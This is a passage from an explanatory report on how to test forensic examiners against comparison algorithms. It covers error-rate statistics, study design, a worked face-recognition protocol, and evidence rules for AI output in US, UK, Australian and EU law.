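Novices gave more correct answers than examiners but also made more mistakes. Bird and colleagues concluded that knowing when there is enough information to answer is part of handwriting expertise. Robson and colleagues are not convinced, because telling novices to answer only when they are very confident would probably make them abstain more often too.

They recommend asking, for every pair, both whether the items share a source and whether the evidence is good enough to report. In their own fingerprint data, examiners had rated every pair from 1 ("sure different") to 12 ("sure same"). If the two middle ratings, which make up 14% of the answers, are treated as "inconclusive", the examiners' leanings were right on 64% of those pairs and 86% of the others. A test that let examiners abstain instead of answering would not have recorded their leanings on the inconclusive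 pairs. Asking both questions also lets testers compare examiners and algorithms at the same share of cases answered, as described earlier.

Averaging examiners who use different thresholds can also make them look less accurate than an equally able algorithm. Suppose two examiners are equally good at telling same-source pairs from different-source pairs. In the bell-curve model that Thompson used, with both curves equally wide and their centres two standard deviations apart, a strict examiner might identify 50% of same-source pairs and 2% of different-source pairs, and a lenient one 93% and 31%. Their average is 72% and 17%. An algorithm with the same ability, set to falsely identify 17% of different-source pairs, would find 85% of same-source pairs, 13 points more than the examiners' average.

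*Docs are ROCs* (2020), a paper on comparing doctors with algorithms, recommends fitting a single curve through all the doctors' results, a method researchers already use to combine medical studies. Testers can then compare the algorithm with that curve. The paper applies the method to a large breast-screening study, in which only a few of the radiologists did as badly as the simple average of their results suggested.

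### Training data and software version

The result also depends on which algorithm people are compared with. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 6,214 other defendants from the same Florida county, using only the facts that participants saw. With 48% of defendants rearrested, people with feedback were right 64% of the time, about level with COMPAS at 65% but 4 points behind the simple model at 68%.

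Training data can change how a system works as well as how often it is right. Firestone describes neural networks that classified pictures mostly by texture, so they labelled a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues retrained such a network on pictures with swapped textures, which left shape as the only reliable clue. The retrained network labelled the same picture a cat. The limitation came from the training pictures rather than the network's design.

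A test result applies only to one version of a program, trained on particular data and used at a particular threshold. The testers should fix all three before the test and keep the items secret from the developers. The people or weapons in the test should not appear in the training data. When a new version comes out, the testers need to run it on items that its developers have not seen. They can hold back part of the collection for this.

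### How many cases

Even a well-designed test can be too small to support the claim. Suppose an examiner or an algorithm makes no false identifications on n independent different-source pairs. If its true rate of false identifications is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n when n is larger than 30.

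| Different-source pairs, none falsely identified | Highest plausible false identification rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the 2018 face test. A system that made no false identifications on that test could still be wrong about almost one in three different-person pairs.

To show that an error rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 pairs with no errors. If they find one error, they need about 4,700 pairs. Even if the true rate is 0.05%, the chance of no errors in 3,000 pairs is only 22%, so testers should plan for many more pairs or choose a higher limit.

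An algorithm can compare 3,000 pairs in minutes. An examiner who takes half an hour over each would need 1,500 hours, most of a working year. Seventy-five examiners could share the work at 40 pairs each, but a good result would then be evidence of the group's average accuracy and little evidence of any one examiner's. The pairs also have to be independent, so having many examiners judge the same few pairs, as in the cartridge-case test, does not increase the number of pairs.

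### Variation between examiners and between cases

Examiners differ in skill and cases differ in difficulty, so the result depends on which examiners and which cases the testers happen to include. A study with many of one and few of the other gives an uncertain answer. If every examiner judges every pair, the uncertainty in the group's average accuracy follows from

variance of the average = (variance between examiners ÷ number of examiners) + (variance between pairs ÷ number of pairs) + (remaining variance ÷ number of answers).

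The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose examiners are right about 80% of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between examiners, 25 between pairs and 30 for everything else.

| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 examiners, all judging the same 20 pairs | 1,000 | 5.8 points |
| 500 examiners, all judging the same 20 pairs | 10,000 | 5.6 points |
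| 50 examiners, each judging 20 different pairs | 1,000 | 1.9 points |

As with the 2018 face test, recruiting more examiners barely reduces the standard error, but spreading the same work over 1,000 pairs cuts it by two thirds. Examiners who see different pairs are harder to compare with one another, so it makes sense to give each pair to two or three of them.

Treating the 1,000 answers in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 points, less than a quarter of the correct figure. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* examines a study with this mistake, in which 11 veterinary radiologists and an AI system read many of the same 50 cases. The analysis counted more than 16,000 separate findings and used a statistical test that assumes independent observations, so it probably overstated how significant the results were.

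Radiologists deal with this problem by using multi-reader, multi-case studies. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires this design before it approves imaging products. Typical radiologists read images from the kind of patients the product is meant for, without knowing who is ill or how common the illness is in the set. Either every radiologist reads every case or each reads only some of them. The cases come in random order, and if a radiologist reads the same case twice, the readings are usually at least a month apart.

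The analysis then treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger groups. One common method, the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis, calculates an AUC for each reader and accounts for the correlation between readers' results that comes from seeing the same cases. The resulting margin of error applies to other readers and cases of the same kind. An algorithm that always gives the same score to the same pair counts as a single fixed reader, but its result still depends on which cases it received.

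Cuellar and colleagues recommend this approach for firearms examiners because in almost all the studies they reviewed, several examiners judged several cases. The FDA's free iMRMC software calculates how many examiners and cases a study needs.

### Better, or no worse

A laboratory may want to know whether an algorithm is more accurate than its examiners, or only whether it is no worse, which may be enough if, for example, the algorithm is faster. The laboratory would use a superiority test to check whether chance could explain the algorithm's lead, and a non-inferiority test to check whether the algorithm could be worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. Both tests can use the same confidence interval, which is the range of differences in accuracy that fit the data.

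Suppose the testers subtract the examiners' false identification rate from the algorithm's and allow a margin of 2 percentage points.

| Confidence interval for the difference, in points | What the test supports |
|---|---|
| −4 to −1 | The algorithm makes fewer false identifications |
| −3 to +1 | It is no worse, but may not be better |
| −6 to +6 | Neither claim |
| +0.5 to +1.5 | It is worse, but by less than the margin |

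The third result means only that the test was too small to tell, not that the methods tied. Showing that two methods are nearly equal takes a lot of data. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) calculated that showing software matched human readers at judging medical images, to within a set margin, would take at least 640 cases, 160 for each of four readers.

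The margin also needs a justification. Examiners had a false identification rate of 0.2% in the 2022 fingerprint test, so a margin of 1 percentage point would let an algorithm with a rate of 1.2%, six times as high, count as "no worse". For rare errors, a ratio may be a better margin, such as no more than 1.5 times the examiners' rate, although this requires far more cases.

### A protocol for one task

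The robbery case from the beginning can serve as an example. A laboratory wants to know whether a face recognition program could compare stills from shop cameras with custody photographs as well as its examiners do. The numbers below are invented but realistic.

1. The testers write down the claim. On stills with 30 to 60 pixels between the eyes, one named version of the program makes false identifications at most 2 points more often than qualified examiners working alone, and it recognises more of the same-person pairs. They will test the second part only if the first succeeds.

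2. They build the answer key by filming 1,500 volunteers on ordinary shop cameras and photographing them on another day. Of these, 500 appear in same-person pairs and the other 1,000 make up 500 different-person pairs. Nobody appears in more than one pair. Since two random strangers are too easy to tell apart, the testers match people by age, sex and general appearance, using judges and software that take no further part.

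3. They recruit 75 examiners who meet a written standard of training and currently do this work. Each examiner receives 40 pairs, so three examiners judge every pair. The number of same-person pairs varies from 16 to 24 per examiner, and nobody learns the range. A group of 75 novices gets the same sets as a check on difficulty.

4. The examiners have three months, their normal tools and the original video files, but no feedback and no contact with one another. At half an hour per pair, the work takes each of them about 20 hours. For every pair they give a rating from −3 to +3, a forced choice between "same" and "different", and a statement of whether they would report that choice in casework.

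5. The developers hand over the program, state what data they trained it on and never see the test images. The testers set its threshold on pictures of other people, filmed in the same way, and then lock it. Somebody with no stake in the outcome runs the program on all 1,000 pairs, using the same video files.

6. Before anyone sees a result, the testers publish the plan. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks for the hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules in advance, along with any departures from the plan that the testers will allow. It also asks them to check the items and the scoring code beforehand. A trial run with made-up answers could catch a slip like the file-naming error in the 2022 fingerprint test.

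7. The testers analyse the forced choices with a multi-reader, multi-case method. Suppose the examiners falsely identify 5% of the different-person pairs and the program 3%, with a confidence interval for the difference of −4.2 to +0.2 points. The upper end is below the margin of 2, so the program is no worse, but the interval includes zero, so the testers cannot call it better at avoiding false identifications.

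8. They then turn to the same-person pairs. If the examiners recognise 60% and the program 70%, with an interval of +4 to +16 points, the program is better on this measure and the whole claim stands. The ratings provide a further comparison of ranking ability, and the examiners' statements about what they would report allow a comparison in which both sides skip the same share of pairs.

9. The report gives the full counts for both sides, the spread of results between individual examiners, and how many examiners dropped out or left pairs unanswered. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, adds the number of people who took part and any important difference between the human test and the AI test. Here those would include the examiners' three months and the program's fixed threshold.

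For the program itself, the testers can follow *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah et al., 2025), which extends a medical checklist with 18 new or modified items and had more than 240 contributors. It covers where the data came from, how the testers evaluated the AI, and whether it might work less well for some groups of people. In the face test, that means reporting error rates by age, sex and ethnicity, with margins of error that will be wide for the smaller groups.

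The testers publish every answer to every pair under code numbers so others can check the analysis. They keep the images private if the volunteers have not agreed to publication. From the start, they also hold back a few hundred pairs, filmed with additional volunteers, to test the program's next version.

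## What a result can justify in practice

In the invented test above, the face recognition program recognised 70% of the same-person pairs and falsely identified 3% of the different-person pairs, compared with 60% and 5% for the examiners. These figures alone don't justify using the program in the laboratory, because real cases also have to resemble the test in the task, the images, the people, the threshold, the software version and how police or courts use the answer. If any of these differ, the result may not hold.

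### From the test to one robbery

Suppose the laboratory wants to run the program on the still from the shop robbery and the suspect's custody photograph. In the test, the task was to decide whether one still showed one given person. The task is the same here if detectives arrested the suspect because a witness named him, but not if they found him by running the still through a custody database with the same program. In that case they arrested him because his score was high, so a high score in the laboratory adds nothing. The closest face among 100,000 strangers is also likely to be a better look-alike than any the testers found by matching volunteers for age, sex and appearance.

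The images may differ too. The volunteers were bareheaded, but the robber wore a cap. The laboratory films new volunteers in caps and finds that the program now recognises 50% of same-person pairs and falsely identifies 5% of different-person pairs.

Firearms examiners face the same problem. *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), by a working group made up mostly of examiners, explains what the study of damaged bullets by Hicklin, Parks and colleagues means for casework. In that study, examiners answered "inconclusive" or "unsuitable" far more often for bullets from one Glock model, whose barrel has rounded grooves instead of sharp-edged ones, than for bullets from conventional barrels. The group warns against assuming that results for one combination of gun and ammunition apply to another.

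The 3% is an average, so it matters who was in the test. Suppose the suspect belongs to an ethnic group that supplied 100 of the 500 different-person pairs, and the program falsely identified 7 of those pairs and 8 of the other 400. The total is still 15 in 500, but the rate for the suspect's group is 7%. With only 100 pairs, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

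The threshold the testers locked misses 30% of true matches, so a laboratory manager may lower it. If the scores follow the bell-curve model used earlier for examiners, with curves of equal width, a threshold that finds 90% of same-person pairs will also falsely match about 13% of different-person pairs.

| Situation | Same-person pairs recognised | Different-person pairs falsely identified | Likelihood ratio of a "same person" answer |
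|---|---|---|---|
| Program, as tested | 70% | 3% | 23 |
| Program, robber in a cap | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Program, suspect's ethnic group | 70% | 7% | 10 |
| Program, lower threshold | 90% | 13% | 7 |
| Examiners, as tested | 60% | 5% | 12 |

Each change makes the program's answer weaker evidence than the examiners' answer was in the original test. That doesn't prove that examiners would do better in the new situation. A cap hides part of the face from them as well, so the laboratory would have to test them on the new pairs too.

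The developer may also replace the program before the trial. A new version can rank faces better but give every pair a higher score, so that more pairs of different people pass the old threshold. The laboratory held back some pairs to check for this. If 150 of them show different people and the new version falsely identifies none, its true false identification rate could still be as high as 2%.

Detectives can use a comparison result as a lead if they look for independent evidence before arresting anyone, which police have not always done after face searches. A program is useful as a second opinion only if it catches mistakes that examiners make, and its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it does. In court, the strength of the result matters most. A likelihood ratio of 23 is good evidence against a man if other facts already make him as likely as not to be the robber. If he is one of 1,000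 local men who are equally likely to have done it, the odds after the comparison are still about 43 to 1 against his being the robber.

On these figures, the laboratory's director could justify running the tested version of the algorithm alongside the examiners on stills of bareheaded people. The director would need more tests with caps and with people from the suspect's ethnic group before reporting the algorithm's answer in the robbery case.

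### What courts and standards require

PCAST similarly distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and PCAST wanted more than one study, by separate groups. In 2016 it found only one suitably designed study of firearms analysis and concluded that the field did not meet this standard. Validity as applied requires that the expert in a court case can carry out the method reliably, did so in that case, and reports error rates from tests whose samples resemble the evidence. The laboratory's face test is a single study, so it would not establish foundational validity however well the testers ran it.

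PCAST could only advise, but Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence binds US federal courts. The party calling an expert must show that the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the expert has applied these reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added to the rule the standard of proof for these requirements, "more likely than not". According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, the change was made because many courts had been treating the requirements as points for the jury to weigh instead of conditions for admitting the evidence.

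To assess reliability, judges often use the factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They consider whether scientists have tested the method, whether it has passed peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. A head-to-head test provides evidence on whether the method has been tested and on its error rate. But *Daubert* doesn't require a method to be more accurate than its rivals, so a court could admit either the examiners' testimony or the algorithm's results even if the other made half as many errors.

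In common-law countries, expert evidence is admissible only if it can help the judge or jury reach a decision they could not reach unaided. Basu and colleagues conclude that a court should not admit a voice-comparison system unless it is more accurate than the judge's or jurors' own listening. Testing a system against untrained people is therefore legally important, even though it does not help a laboratory choose between software and its staff.

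Courts have usually decided the point without any such test. In *Bulejcik v The Queen* (1996), the High Court of Australia called recognising a speaker "a commonplace of human experience" and let jurors compare voices themselves, provided the judge warned them. In *United States v Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal court in Puerto Rico excluded a voice expert because it thought the jury "perfectly well-equipped" to do the comparison. In *R v Flynn* (2008), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the trial judge should not have admitted police officers' voice identifications, partly because the recordings were so poor, but it thought the jury could still attempt the comparison. In an Ontario case in 2018, Morrison presented a likelihood ratio from a system validated under the conditions of the case. The opposing lawyer asked why the judge could not simply listen, and relied on a study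 more than ten years old. The later experiment, in which none of the 169 listeners did as well as the algorithm, answers that question well for recordings like those it used.

Laboratory standards deal more closely with how well the test matches the case. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (2021), by Morrison and colleagues, covers how to decide whether a system is good enough for its output to be used in court. The practitioner should state which population and recording conditions are relevant, test the system on recordings that represent them, and show the court the results, so that the other side can dispute those choices. In the procedure Durán and colleagues describe, the expert calibrates the system on some of these recordings and tests it on the rest.

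Neither ISO 21043, the international standard for forensic science, nor the Forensic Science Regulator's Code of Practice for England and Wales obliges a laboratory to adopt an algorithm because it outperformed examiners in a test. The parts of ISO 21043 on analysis, interpretation and reporting appeared in 2025. The interpretation part centres on the likelihood ratio but does not require a computer to produce it. It separates investigative work, which generates explanations, from evaluative work, which weighs evidence for a court. The Code has had statutory force since October 2023. Laboratories must validate a method against a written account of what its users need before applying it to the kinds of casework the Code covers, and experts must declare whether they comply. A breach does not in itself make evidence inadmissible, but a court may take it into account.

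### Rules on AI evidence in late 2026

Rule 702 covers an examiner whose testimony relies on the program. It does not clearly cover output that a party offers without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the software but does not know how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives an extreme example from law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who writes that no US evidence rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

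The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707, released for comment in August 2025. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the Rule 702 tests if that rule would have applied to the same conclusion from a witness. According to the committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), it heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association wrote that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The US Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative future need, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad, since it could cover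 much more than AI.

The committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026. The new draft applies only to AI, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. The robbery needed the same checks because of the cap and the suspect's ethnic group.

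The advisory committee did not release the new draft for comment, and in June its parent body, the Standing Committee, left the proposal for further study. The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from LCJ, a US lawyers' group. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 therefore remains a draft with no legal force, and the advisory committee would have to publish the revised text for comment before taking it further.

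A companion draft, Rule 901(c), concerns recordings that one side calls deepfakes. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that the recording was fabricated. The other side would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. If judges accepted a detector's output as enough evidence for the first step, the detector's false alarm rate would determine how often honest parties had to defend genuine recordings. The committee is keeping this draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported dealing with deepfake disputes.

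The EU, by contrast, regulates the tools themselves. Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

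Those duties do not apply yet. The deadline for providers of Annex III systems to comply has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, made the change and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that one of these standards, on quality management, has been published and the rest are unfinished.

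Providers also need to know whether the high-risk rules cover their product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer examples to help them decide. Forensic comparison software is hard to classify because a likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence, which is not quite the same as its reliability.

### Replacing, keeping or phasing in

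Morrison wants laboratories to replace human perception and judgement with measurements, statistical models and likelihood ratios, and to calibrate and validate these under the conditions of the case. A strong argument for this is that programs are far easier to test than people. Basu and colleagues note that developers routinely test speaker-recognition systems on tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. Most entrants in NIST's 2010 exercise with human listeners completed 15 pairs. A program also gives the same answer for the same pair every time, and outside information, such as a suspect's confession, does not affect that answer. People still have to choose the relevant population and conditions, but they can do so before they see the result, and the defence can examine their choices.

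The approach depends on having enough suitable data, which Mattijssen and colleagues lacked for their cartridge cases. A laboratory that receives a recording of a threat shouted in a rare dialect through a closed door may find no similar recordings to calibrate its system on. Morrison's supporters can fairly reply that nobody has measured examiners' accuracy under such conditions either, so the lack of data is a reason for caution about both examiners and systems.

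Many practitioners would keep the examiner in charge. An examiner can point to a scar or an ear lobe, and jurors can look for themselves. Examiners also notice things outside the question they were given, such as a still that somebody has sharpened with an app or two frames that show different men, whereas a program compares whatever it receives. In *Flynn*, phonetics specialists said the recordings were too poor to compare. Software would probably have returned a number unless somebody had set a minimum quality. An examiner also has to defend the opinion under oath, with a professional reputation at stake.

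Examiners can explain their conclusions, be held accountable for mistakes and notice the unusual. These are real advantages, but they are not evidence of accuracy. The FBI's hair examiners could have pointed to similar features in the 11% of matches that DNA later disproved, and being accountable for a mistake does not prevent it. The ability to notice the unusual would raise accuracy, and researchers can test it. In the experiments by Carragher and Hancock, members of the public failed to catch a computer's mistakes even on faces that people normally find easy. Practitioners most need an experiment that tests whether trained examiners would do better.

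Swofford and Christophe Champod, a forensic scientist in Lausanne, proposed in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (2021) that laboratories adopt algorithms gradually, through a series of levels. At the lowest level, examiners work without an algorithm. At higher levels, an algorithm supports or checks their work, then informs their conclusion, and at the highest levels it does most or all of the evaluation. Examiners have often resisted algorithms, and a laboratory that starts at a low level can train its staff, find faults and prepare for court challenges before anyone's liberty depends on the software.

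In the robbery laboratory, the first stage might last a year. Examiners would record their conclusions, somebody else would then run the program, and a second examiner who knew neither answer would review the disagreements. The records would show how often the examiners and the program disagreed, but usually not which was right. The laboratory would therefore need to slip test pairs with known answers into the work before it could justify moving up a level.

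If the program is already much more accurate, gradual adoption may lead to errors that the program would have avoided, because examiners can still overrule it. This happened when members of the public received a good algorithm's advice. A laboratory could also stay at the first stage indefinitely and claim to have reformed. To prevent this, it can decide in advance what test result will trigger the next step. Of the three positions, gradual adoption fits the uneven evidence best, because the right starting level can differ from field to field. Judges who compare voices by ear have little basis for overruling a validated system, while examiners of damaged bullets have not yet been compared with a strong algorithm on the same material.

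### Reliability in place of explanation

The practitioners' point about explanation raises a harder problem, because it seems unfair to use a neural network's answer against a defendant if nobody can say how the network reached it. Durán and colleagues argue that a court is still justified in believing an algorithm's likelihood ratio if there are good grounds for thinking that the process behind it is reliable, even if it sometimes errs. People rely on weather forecasts in the same way, without understanding the physics, because they have good reason to trust how forecasters produce them.

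They call this view computational reliabilism and sort the grounds into three types. Technical grounds include validation of the algorithm, its forensic use and its performance in the conditions of the case. Scientific grounds include the knowledge that faces and voices carry identifying information. Societal grounds include agreement among scientists and use by trained, certified practitioners.

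High accuracy and an explanation are not enough, even together, to justify believing an algorithm's output. In 2016 Wu and Zhang presented a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. They could have explained its answers by listing the features it used, such as the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose. But no scientific theory links such features to criminal behaviour, so Durán and colleagues conclude that nobody is justified in believing the output.

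One objection is that reliability is an average. A program that errs on 1% of pairs may have erred on this one, and an explanation might reveal the error. The network that recognised wolves by the snow behind them illustrates the risk. Tests can expose this kind of fault, as photographs of huskies in snow would have done, but somebody first has to suspect that the snow matters. Explanations are therefore useful for deciding what to test, even when they are too rough to show that a particular answer is right.

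Defendants also need a way to challenge the evidence. Counsel can ask an examiner which features mattered, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules acknowledges that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A program does have one advantage for the defence, whose expert can run hundreds of other pairs through it, more than any examiner would have time to compare. To do this, the defence must be able to obtain the right version of the software. Under the committee's draft note, judges would consider whether opponents and independent evaluators have access, for example through research licences. Without access, they cannot check claims of reliability made by the people who sell or use the program.

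The societal grounds are the weakest part of the argument, because agreement among experts is good evidence only if it follows published tests. Durán and colleagues expect judges and jurors to rely on these grounds most, as people without technical training must. But courts accepted microscopic hair comparison for decades on the same basis, with trained practitioners and broad professional agreement, before DNA testing showed how often it was wrong.

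Under the draft note to Rule 707, if nobody can explain a system's process, a judge should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown it to be reliable. That party could still succeed by having an expert explain how the system learned and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. This is close to what Durán and colleagues propose, with the burden of proof on the party offering the evidence. Examiners should face the same demand, because naming the features they relied on does not show how often they are right. In the robbery case, the defence would probably learn more by testing the program on pairs of men in caps than by studying a description of the network.
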